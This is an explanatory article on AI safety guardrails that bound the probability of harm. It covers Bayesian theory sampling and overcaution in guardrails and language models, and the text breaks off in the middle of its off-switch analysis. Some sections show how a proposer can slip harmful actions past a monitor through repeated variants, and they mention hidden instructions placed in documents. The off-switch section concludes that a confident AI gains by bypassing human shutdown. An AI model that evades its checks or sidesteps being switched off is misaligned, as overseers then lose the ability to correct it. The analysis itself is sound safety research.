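The same ambiguity can arise inside a neural network. A network that predicts hospital records accurately might contain the information that the alarm is off, yet still answer that a patient didn't bleed, because the records will show no bleed. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model's answers to reflect what it internally represents as true. Training on answers that people have checked may not be enough, because a network that reports the truth and one that reports what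 a person would conclude from the records give the same answers whenever the checkers are right.

When the harm-bound paper came out, one of its authors anticipated an objection in an online forum that the hard part is getting the oracle the theorems assume, and that getting it requires advances such as solving this problem. The author agreed that it probably does.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution in the 2026 paper. If the Explainer's stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent and the training loss rises.

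A sentence such as "the patient bled" is expected to get its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations and laboratory measurements. A network that used the sentence to mean "someone recorded a bleed" would need a separate explanation for patients whose blood counts fell without a recorded bleed, which would make its account of the data longer and less probable.

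This is fairly convincing for bleeds, which leave many traces besides the alarm, but less convincing for harms that leave few traces or for an action that falsifies all the records at once.

This doesn't cover beliefs that a network can't put into words, but the authors argue that their safety theorem doesn't require a full solution. A hidden goal would have to either appear in explanations that people can inspect or cause a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which the theorem covers through its two unmeasured factors.

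The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so if falsified records have distorted it, a Predictor can count as safe while patients are bleeding.

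## Whether a neural network can compute the bound

Even if the true theory is on the list and the designers have defined harm well, a guardrail still has to calculate the bound before each action. In the harm-bound paper's experiment, Bengio and colleagues could calculate the posterior weights exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, they propose training neural networks to approximate the weights. Such networks do well on small problems, but they can miss plausible theories entirely, and the training error may not reveal this.

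### Two calculations

Under Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior weight is its prior times the probability it gave the data, divided by the sum of that product over all theories. The sum is hard to compute because there can be so many theories. For example, each theory might be a causal graph, which is a set of arrows, with no loops, showing which variables directly affect which others. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, ten allow about 4 × 10^18, and twenty allow about 2 × 10^72. If theories are computer programs, there are about 10^30 different 100-bit programs.

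The guardrail must also search the plausible theories for one that predicts harm, with a new search for each action. Drawing theories at random from the posterior is slow. It takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of finding a theory with one millionth of the weight. In his February 2024 essay, Bengio suggests training a network to sample theories as if the action were known to cause harm. Each theory is then drawn with probability proportional to its posterior weight times the probability of harm it predicts. For the second hospital patient, the blocked-clearance theory has 2% of the posterior but would make up 75% of these draws.

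Bengio and colleagues add that the sampler could run at a low "temperature", which means raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. With a power of 4, blocked clearance would make up 99.5% of the draws.

A search that finds no dangerous theory is reassuring only if it would have found one that existed. Bengio would therefore prefer a proof that none exists. One method, branch and bound, sorts the theories into groups, calculates an upper limit on the danger in each group, and discards the groups whose limit is low enough. Useful limits are hard to calculate for arbitrary programs, because changing one bit can change everything a program does.

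The strong bound needs the complete set of theories that pass the plausibility cut-off. According to the harm-bound paper, approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A network can get 99.99% of the posterior weight right and still leave out the one theory that determines the bound. The Scientist AI's guardrail averages over theories instead of searching for this set, but the average can also be far too low if a dangerous theory is missing.

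### How a network learns to sample theories

Amortized inference moves most of the computation into training. As *From Mice to Trains* (2026) explains, developers train a network once and then reuse it on new data with negligible computation, whereas older methods start a new calculation each time. Bengio also expects a network to use regularities among theories to evaluate many it has never encountered.

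A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds a theory piece by piece, choosing each piece at random with learned probabilities. Training aims to make the probability of producing each finished theory proportional to a score. If the score is the theory's prior times the probability the theory gave the data, the network samples from the posterior. The score is much easier to calculate than the posterior weight because it involves only one theory.

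Suppose a hospital wants to know whether another medicine changes the level of a drug in the blood, and whether that level affects bleeding. There are four possible graphs, and the scores shown here are invented.

| Graph | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 5% |
| Medicine → level | 2 | 10% |
| Level → bleeding | 3 | 15% |
| Both arrows | 14 | 70% |

The network starts with no arrows, and at each step it either stops or adds one. We can picture 20 units of water entering at the empty graph, where 1 unit stops. The graph with both arrows must receive 14 units, and since either arrow can come first, 7 units can arrive by each route. "Medicine → level" must therefore receive 9 units, of which 2 stop there and 7 flow on. "Level → bleeding" must receive 10, of which 3 stop there and 7 flow on. The right probabilities for the first step are then 1/20 for stopping, 9/20 for adding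 "medicine → level" and 10/20 for adding "level → bleeding".

The network doesn't know these flows in advance. Training adjusts its probabilities until every pair of neighbouring graphs is in balance. If G′ is G with one more arrow, the condition is

score(G′) × P(last arrow) × P(stop at G) = score(G) × P(add the arrow to G) × P(stop at G′)

where P(last arrow) is 1 divided by the number of arrows in G′, since any of them could have come last. For the empty graph and "medicine → level", the left side is 2 × 1 × 1/20 and the right side is 1 × 9/20 × 2/9. Both equal 0.1. The sum of all the scores, 20, does not appear in the condition, so nobody has to calculate it.

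### The scale reached so far

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) used this method on causal graphs. With five variables, they could list all 29,281 graphs and check the network against the exact posterior. In 20 such tests, each with 100 observations, the network's probabilities for individual arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 variables, an exact check was impossible, but the method recovered the graph that generated the data about as well as older methods.

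The flow network did less well on real data. Deleu and colleagues applied it to 5,400 measurements of proteins in immune cells, some taken after experimenters had disturbed the cells. They measured how often each method gave a higher probability to an arrow in the biologists' reference graph than to one outside it. Guessing would score 50%. The flow network scored 70% and an older sampling method 67%. An exact calculation by other researchers, which covers single arrows but not whole graphs, scored 82%. The approximation thus lost much of the information in the posterior, even with few variables.

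A later extension, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), samples the numerical strength of each effect along with the arrows. Some recent networks learn from many simulated datasets whose causal graphs are known, and can then estimate the posterior for a new dataset directly. *DCD-PFN* (2026) applies this approach to causal graphs, and *PRIM* (2026) uses it to trace the cause of a fault. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) warns that the theoretical properties of fully amortized methods are still poorly understood. Its own network predicts only how well a graph fits the data, and an established algorithm does the search and so keeps its guarantees.

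Flow-network training also works on language models. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) applied it to a model with 6 billion parameters. With ten labelled examples, the model was 10.9 percentage points better at telling subjective from objective text than after ordinary fine-tuning. *FlowRL* (2025) used a similar objective for mathematical reasoning, but its training was unstable. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the instability to a small extra network that had to learn the sum of the scores. It replaced that network with an estimate from answers the model had already sampled, and training then remained stable in models of up to 235 billion parameters.

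These large models sample answers in proportion to a reward, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, rather than theories of the world in proportion to a posterior. The results therefore show that the training method can handle very large networks, but not how accurate a posterior over theories would be at that size. Liu and colleagues prove only that a model with zero training error has the right distribution, and they point out that training may not reach zero error.

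### Missing theories, spurious theories and inaccurate weights

Bengio's essay divides a network's mistakes into three kinds. The network can miss a theory that deserves substantial weight, include one that deserves almost none, or find the right theories but give them slightly wrong weights. The next table shows an example of each for the second hospital patient, using α = 0.01 and C = 5%.

| Network's mistake | Average chance of a bleed | Strong bound | Decision by the strong bound |
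|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 60% | Block |
| It misses blocked clearance | 0.4% | 4% | Allow |
| It adds a false theory with 10% of the weight and a 90% chance of a bleed | 10.4% | 90% | Block |
| It gives blocked clearance 1.5% of the weight instead of 2% | 1.3% | 60% | Block |

Only the missing theory makes the guardrail approve the dangerous dose. A false theory that predicts harm makes the guardrail too cautious, but the true theory is still available. Developers can also catch false theories fairly easily by sampling theories from the network and checking them against the data. They can use the training error to measure how inaccurate the weights are, and correct them with more training.

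These two kinds of mistake are harmless only within limits. If the network gave blocked clearance 0.9% of the weight, the theory would fall below the cut-off and the guardrail would allow the dose. A designer who knew that every weight was correct to within a factor of three could compensate by dividing α by three. False theories that predict safety can also cause harm under a rule that averages, because one that received half of the total weight and predicted no bleeds would halve the estimated risk.

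### Why a missing theory stays hidden

Sampling from the network doesn't reveal a missing theory, because the network almost never produces it. The training error can also look small, because training usually checks the balance condition only on theories that the network produces. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates the problem with a chain of states that has a high score at the far end. An untrained network continues with probability 1/2 at each state, so it reaches the end of a 30-step chain about once in a billion attempts. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), the network gets little training signal from regions it rarely visits, so it continues to visit them rarely.

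More computing power alone may not solve this. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, trained 64 flow networks on a genome-design task with 1,024 best designs and a fixed total number of samples. When the networks learned to divide the possible designs among themselves, they found 39% of the best ones. Independently trained networks found 31%, and 64 copies of a single network found 20%. On another problem with a few isolated peaks, adding networks did not help any of the methods, because the difficulty was reaching a peak at all.

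The limit on samples was deliberate, since testing a real design is expensive. Scoring a theory takes only computation, so developers could draw far more samples. But the number of attempts it takes to find a theory grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps needed to build it.

Bengio's main remedy is a second, more exploratory sampler that proposes theories the main network neglects. Researchers have since built several versions. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) describes two: one trains an auxiliary sampler to sample where the main one has large errors, and the other trains a series of samplers, each on what the previous ones did not cover. Bengio also suggests sampling more theories before a difficult decision, as the Go program AlphaGo searches ahead to refine its network's first guess.

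Bengio would also have the AI read the scientific literature and consider every theory in it. Citing a published theory takes few bits, so these theories would have a relatively high prior, and developers could check that the network gives weight to those that fit the data. If this worked, the network would miss only theories that people had missed too. That would be valuable in a hospital, where doctors have documented many drug interactions, but less so for a new technology whose dangers nobody has described. Bengio also wants the AI's theories to be readable so that people can inspect them, but inspection wouldn't reveal theories the AI had missed.

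The Scientist AI has the same weakness. If its Explainer never generates the hypothesis that the patient is taking another medicine, the Predictor's average can leave out that risk.

### Safety margins

If developers know how far a network's estimates can be from the posterior, they can leave a margin. Bengio and colleagues give a general rule for this margin in their 2026 paper. Suppose the estimate is within one percentage point of the posterior for 99% of queries. A guardrail that must keep the posterior probability of harm below 5% would then approve only actions with an estimate below 4%, and its approvals would respect the limit for 99% of queries. The same network would be useless for enforcing a limit of one in a million, because its error is far larger than the limit.

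The paper assumes that the error shrinks towards zero with more training, for all but a vanishing share of queries. It doesn't prove this or give the size of the error for a particular network. The authors suggest developing a separate estimator of the error, so that the guardrail could be stricter where the network is unreliable. Until then, they recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. Abstaining only on unfamiliar inputs would require a way to recognise them, which Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also needs.

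Under the same assumption, the paper shows that confident mistakes, such as an estimate below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, become rare. But a trained network can still make such mistakes on unusual queries. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when someone tests it under new conditions. The mistakes are rare among the queries the system receives in use, and those queries may change if another program chooses them.

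### When a proposer searches for gaps

Suppose a guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000. If 1% of the actions it receives are harmful, it will let through about one harmful action in every 100,000. Now suppose another program proposes 10,000 variants of a harmful action, and the guardrail's mistakes on them are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

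On average it misses ten. A proposer that isn't aiming at harm can still find them if it looks for actions that earn a high reward and pass the check, in a setting where some harmful actions are rewarding.

With a better guardrail, the proposer has to search longer to get a harmful action through. If the guardrail missed one harmful action in a million, trying 10,000 variants would get one through about 1% of the time, and trying a million would do so 63% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, but real variants resemble one another, so the guardrail may catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. If it gave every variant the same verdict, searching wouldn't help the proposer, and the chance of a miss would stay at one in 1,000. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases.

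The harm-bound paper leaves open how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to find such loopholes. One reason Bengio's essay gives for his plan to use the same network to choose and check actions is that a theory missing from the check is then missing from the planning too. The planner can't deliberately exploit a mechanism that the network doesn't represent, though its actions may still trigger that mechanism by accident.

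Limiting the number of proposals also helps. With ten variants and a miss rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one miss is about 1%. A second guardrail would help only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first's, and separate training doesn't ensure this. In the genome-design experiment, separately trained networks often found the same designs and so failed to find many of the same ones.

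People may also search for gaps, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the AI reads. The 2026 paper excludes such attacks from its guarantee. Its authors expect some protection from the way the Scientist AI stores text, because a hidden instruction would enter only as a record that someone wrote it. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop an attack on the rewriting software itself.

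### What language models can already do

Current language models can do some of the necessary calculations. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra that compared small models' predictions with exact posterior predictions. The paper concludes that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks. This doesn't mean that training follows Bayes' rule.

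*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested larger models on problems with a known answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the most probable of four hypotheses in a simple problem and gave almost no weight to the two that the evidence excluded, but divided the remaining weight wrongly. With reasoning, it calculated the posterior exactly. In a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, oversimplified the numbers when it could only reason, but matched the reference answer when it could also write and run code.

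A guardrail could therefore leave much of the arithmetic to software. But in the simple problem, the prompt supplied the hypotheses and their probabilities, so the test measured only errors in the model's weights. It didn't test whether the model could come up with a hypothesis that nobody had mentioned, and missing one is the more dangerous mistake.

Probabilities should also be consistent with one another. A model might put the second patient's chance of a bleed at 1% if asked directly, while its answers about drug clearance imply 1.6%. The guardrail's decision could then depend on how someone phrased the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 1, and they may rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The Scientist AI's training would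 penalise such inconsistencies, but consistent answers can still be wrong if they all ignore the same theory.

A collection of models or theories, called an ensemble, can stand in for the full posterior. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model writes complete hypotheses in plain English. The method weights each one by how well predictions based on it match known answers, then averages the predictions for a new case. It works with any model that makes predictions, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities are hidden. A hypothesis that the model never writes gets no weight, so the ensemble can miss theories just as a flow network can. The language model also serves as the prior, and the method can sample hypotheses from it but can't calculate the prior probability of a given one. A designer could use such an ensemble to average over theories, but setting α for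 the strong bound would still require an estimate of the true theory's prior.

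## What caution costs, and how small risks add up

Even an exactly calculated harm bound would be of little use if the guardrail refused nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues examined this in an experiment with 1,024 theories, using exact posterior weights and including the true theory, so any faults in the results come from the rules themselves. Capping the risk of each action may also fail to keep the total risk low, because a system can take millions of actions.

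### The exploding bandit

The experiment is a gambling game with ten levers, called arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent can see which. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that are on, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program draws new features and a new hidden list at random for every episode. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, and each one is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024.

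The agent makes up to 25 pulls per episode and updates its posterior after each reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. Each extra point of expected reward makes an arm about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more dangerous, as in a business where profit conflicts with safety. An arm averaging 4 causes an explosion on roughly half of its pulls, an arm averaging 3 on about one in seven, and an arm averaging 2 on about one in 50.

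The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the rejection threshold C. Each guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated risk exceeds C, and the episode ends if all ten arms are forbidden. The first is a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true theory's probability of harm. The second uses the average over theories. The third uses the i.i.d. bound, even though the data are not i.i.d. because the agent's choices affect them. The fourth uses the strong bound.

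| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost none at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low C, many at higher C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Strong bound, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely rejects an arm | Rises with the extra risk, until early deaths start to reduce it at C = 0.1 |
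| Strong bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average, and lower where deaths are higher |
| Strong bound, α near 0 | Few, even at higher C | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| I.i.d. bound | Few | Low, as for the strong bound with α near 0 |

### What a 95% guarantee costs in the game

With a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Under the game's rules, all 1,024 lists have equal weight on the first pull, so at that setting they all pass the cut-off, including the one on which every feature pays. At C = 0.1, the guardrail therefore allows an arm only if at most two of its features are on, which is true of 5.5% of arms. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, and the game ends before the agent has pulled one.

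In the remaining episodes, the agent can pull only the arms with the lowest rewards. Pulling an arm with two features on shows whether those two features yield reward but reveals nothing about the other eight, so most arms stay forbidden however long the agent plays.

A higher α lets the agent play more freely but weakens the guarantee. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero when α is just under 0.001. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the plain average, which is much easier to calculate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the strong bound at settings where the agent can achieve much.

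Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent pulled arms at random and neither rejections nor explosions stopped it. At large α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But it was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 0.5, and the good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. A likely reason is that the high-risk arms are unusual. The average arm earns 2.5 points, and an agent with little data tends to expect something closer to that. A developer who checked only how often the bound held overall could approve a guardrail that underestimates the most dangerous actions.

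Caution appears to sacrifice a lot of reward in the game because the game is designed so that danger and reward rise together. A strict guardrail would lose less reward where most useful actions are safe. On the other hand, a real system would have many more than 1,024 theories, and the true one would have a much smaller prior.

### Overcaution that data can't correct

A false alarm can last forever. Suppose the steady theory is true, so a 50 mg dose carries only a 3% risk of a bleed and would help many patients. With α = 0.0005 and C = 5%, the guardrail still blocks the dose because the threshold theory, which has only 1/1,024 of the steady theory's weight, puts the risk at 60%. Nobody then observes what the dose does, and the two theories agree about every dose up to 40 mg, so results from those doses can't correct the mistake.

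A mentor could break the deadlock, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If the doctor gives one patient 50 mg and no bleed follows, the threshold theory's relative weight falls by more than half, because that outcome had a probability of 40% under the threshold theory and 97% under the steady theory. This takes the threshold theory below the cut-off. With α at one in a million, it would take eight such patients.

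For these demonstrations, the doctor has to take a risk that the system refused, before anyone knows which theory is true. The demonstrations also show only what happens when the doctor prescribes the drug, so a theory that 50 mg is fatal only when the system prescribes it would predict all the results perfectly. That theory is contrived and has a low prior, but a very low cut-off would keep it under consideration.

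Cohen and Hutter prove that their pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, despite its caution. But the agent avoids unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. It follows from their safety theorem that, with the same high probability, the agent's worst-case estimate of value is zero for any plan that begins by causing such an event. This applies to the first cure of a disease as much as to a new kind of disaster, so the mentor would have to achieve the cure before the agent could repeat it. Lowering β would give the agent more freedom to innovate but weaken the protection against new disasters of the same complexity.

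Researchers encountered the drawbacks of pessimism long before these proposals. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 1994 method by Matthias Heger that scores each action by the worst return it might bring. The score can fall after a bad outcome but never rises after a good one. In Heger's example, one policy earns about 311 on average but 44 at worst, and the other always earns about 310, so the cautious choice gives up only about one point on average.

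Gaskett tested Heger's method in 2003, in a simulated world with a cliff and an element of chance, and found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good, because the agent failed to reach its goal. Gaskett also tried a compromise that gives equal weight to the best and the worst next action. It was about as pessimistic, but the agent reached the goal in some runs. If every route carries some chance of a fall, an agent that considers only the worst case has little reason to prefer one route to another. A guardrail that uses the harm bound protects against wrong theories rather than bad luck, but it has the same difficulty if some plausible theory predicts disaster for every action.

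### Needless refusals by deployed models

Today's language models learn when to refuse from training rather than by calculating a harm bound, and they can be overcautious too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound similar.

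In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights. The table shows the results for four of them on OR-Bench, a test set that includes harmless requests with alarming wording.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
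| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused to help build a website for debate about free speech, and declined to respond to a message in which someone expressed pride in being Jewish. Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of accepting harmful ones (−0.03), and Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both. Frequent refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Within a single model there is still a trade-off, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The results suggest that developers gain more by improving a model's ability to tell the two apart than by adjusting its threshold.

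Many of the audited models are small or old, and newer ones have largely mastered the classic tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tried six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that these tests left little room for improvement. Needless refusals persist where a model has to use context. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that listen to speech, found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%, mainly because such models misread background cues that make the words innocent. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found needless refusals especially common in complex conversations with several turns.

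### From one action to a million

If each of n actions independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would have a 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%, chance of causing harm at least once. This accumulation of risk helps explain why even the cheating guardrail lost many episodes at C = 0.1. No arm in the game has a risk just under 10%, so the riskiest arms the guardrail allowed were those that explode on about one pull in 50. Pulling such an arm 25 times still leads to an explosion about 40% of the time.

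| Risk per action | 25 actions | 1,000 actions | 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 22% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000025% | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep a system's lifetime risk of causing harm at or below 1% over a million actions, designers who divide that risk equally can allow each action a risk of only one in 100 million. This works even if the risks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one harm can never exceed the sum of the individual risks.

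The failure chance δ of the strong bound counts only once, because it covers all steps together, but the permitted risk C counts again for each action. The chance of any harm over n actions is therefore at most

δ + n × C

With δ = 1%, the first term alone would use up a lifetime limit of 1%. Designers could instead set δ at 0.5% and C at one in 200 million. The plausibility cut-off would then have to be lower, and a theory that predicts only a tiny risk could block an action.

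In some tasks, no action is safe enough to meet a very strict limit. In the game, even an arm with no rewarding features explodes once in tens of thousands of pulls, because random noise occasionally produces a very high reward. A guardrail with a limit of one in 100 million would therefore forbid every arm, even if it used the true theory.

The formula gives the worst case. If the risk of most actions is far below C, the total risk is far below n × C. But an agent that earns more by taking risks will often choose actions close to the limit, as in the game.

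### Risk budgets

Applying the same risk limit to every action is wasteful if a few valuable actions are much riskier than the rest. Designers can instead give the system a total risk budget and subtract each action's bound from it. Suppose a hospital accepts a total risk of 1%. It could allow 5,000 routine doses with a risk of one in a million each and five urgent treatments with a risk of 0.1% each. Each group would use half the budget. If the hospital divided the 1% equally among all 5,005 decisions, each could carry a risk of only about two in a million, and the guardrail would block all five urgent treatments.

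When the budget runs out, the system has to stop acting or hand over to someone else. Refilling the budget every day would keep it running, but a limit of 1% a day allows a 97% chance of harm over a year. If the system overestimates risk, so that its bound is ten times the true figure, it stops after using only a tenth of the risk the hospital was prepared to accept. Several copies of the system would have to share one budget, or the total risk would grow with the number of copies.

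García and Fernández describe an alternative by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), who subtract a penalty from an agent's expected reward. The penalty is proportional to the probability that the whole run ends in an error, such as a helicopter crash, so it counts the risk of a sequence of actions from the start. But the agent has to crash repeatedly to learn that probability, because it learns by trial and error.

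The Scientist AI has one limit for a single answer, κ, and another for the whole deployment, A_safe. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say developers must establish how the effects of single answers combine before dividing A_safe among those answers. They mention fixed limits, running budgets and periodic resets as options, but leave the analysis to future work.

Suppose each of 100 replies from a chatbot adds 0.1 to the log-odds of serious harm to a user, and these increases accumulate. The total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. At κ = 0.5, the guardrail would release every reply.

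Checking each answer separately can also miss harm that either of two answers would cause alone. Suppose a doctor and a nurse both ask the system about a patient, and either answer would lead to the same overdose. The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, keeping the rule for all other answers the same. If the Predictor forecasts that the nurse will get an answer anyway, withholding the doctor's answer would not prevent the overdose, so the estimated rise in risk is zero. The same is true of the nurse's answer, so the guardrail releases both. Comparing against a system that never answers would reveal the harm, and this is how the paper defines A_safe.

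### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent that refuses every arm in the gambling game loses only its future rewards, but a patient with a dangerous blood clot may die without treatment. In the following invented example, serious harm includes both bleeding caused by the drug and damage caused by the clot.

| Theory | Posterior | Serious harm with treatment | Serious harm without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
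| Normal clearance of the drug | 98% | 1% | 20% |
| Clearance blocked by another medicine | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| Average | | 2.2% | 20% |
| Highest | | 60% | 20% |

At C = 5%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the treatment. With α = 0.01, the strong bound is 60%, so a guardrail that uses it blocks the treatment and leaves the patient with a 20% risk, about nine times the average risk of treating. Comparing the two options by their highest risks gives the same result. If the designers had defined harm as a bleed alone, the guardrail would not count the damage from the clot.

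Neither option here can be guaranteed to carry a risk below 5%, and changing the threshold won't change that. If the patient can wait for the result, a quick test for the other medicine might help by ruling out one of the theories. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the default should be the option with the lowest average risk or the one with the lowest worst-case risk. For agents, the 2026 paper calls for a conservative default action when the proposed action looks too risky, but doesn't settle what the default should be.

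The right default can change with the situation. A self-driving car that is unsure what lies ahead can usually stop on a quiet street, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. The car therefore has to plan ahead so that it can stop safely when it needs to. García and Fernández describe a formal version of this idea by Moldovan and Abbeel, in which an agent may visit only situations from which it can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. This rules out crashing a helicopter, which can't recover by itself, but still allows an agent to injure someone and then return safely.

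Cohen and Hutter's agent falls back on its mentor instead of doing nothing. In a hospital, this works if the doctor on duty can respond before the delay harms the patient. A car that has started to skid can't wait for an answer, so its designers must provide a default that works without a human.

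## Whether the AI will defer, and whether the human can help

A rule that hands decisions to a human makes an AI safer only if the AI follows the rule and the human chooses well. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm each have a programmed rule for querying the mentor. But an AI that pursues a goal may have a reason to get around such a rule, because the human might switch it off before it achieves the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an AI would do better, by its own standards, to leave the decision to a human.

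### The off-switch game

An AI is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The AI aims to maximize U but is uncertain of its value, which the human knows. The AI can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The three options are therefore worth:

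- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the AI's beliefs. Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U and never lower than 0, deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the AI thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative (Theorem 1).

Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human blocks the action when U is −8.

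The gain of 4 exists only because the human's choice depends on U. A doctor who approves 95% of proposals without reading them gives the AI no information, so deferring to that doctor is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, slightly less than acting.

A doctor who does read the proposals will still make mistakes. If the doctor makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U, then

value of deferring = 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e

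If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.1. Its value falls to 1, the same as acting without asking, when the error rate reaches 44%. An AI that is more confident in the action will defer only if the human makes far fewer mistakes.

| AI's probability that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
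| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is certain which action is best gains nothing by asking a human, and if there is any chance the human will make a mistake, it has a reason to bypass the off switch. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

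They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(override)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. An override is a decision that reverses what the AI would otherwise have done. The second term is what the AI would lose if overrides happened at random, so the AI benefits from asking when the human's responsiveness outweighs that loss.

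Later papers relax these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the AI will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version where the AI gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences, and found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing, and this reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

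### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI following the best strategy sometimes avoids being switched off, even when the human it is helping is perfectly rational.

For example, suppose only the AI has seen a patient's blood test, and only the doctor knows the patient's history. The four cases below are equally likely, and the invented numbers give the value of a full dose.

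| | Reassuring history | Worrying history |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood test | +10 | +3 |
| Bad blood test | +5 | −8 |

Although the AI and the doctor want the same thing, they do best if the AI bypasses the doctor half the time. If the AI always asks, the doctor refuses whenever the history is worrying, because the average of +3 and −8 is negative. The average result is then (10 + 5) ÷ 4 = 3.75. If the AI gives the dose without asking when the test is good, and asks only when it is bad, the average rises to (10 + 3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 4.5.

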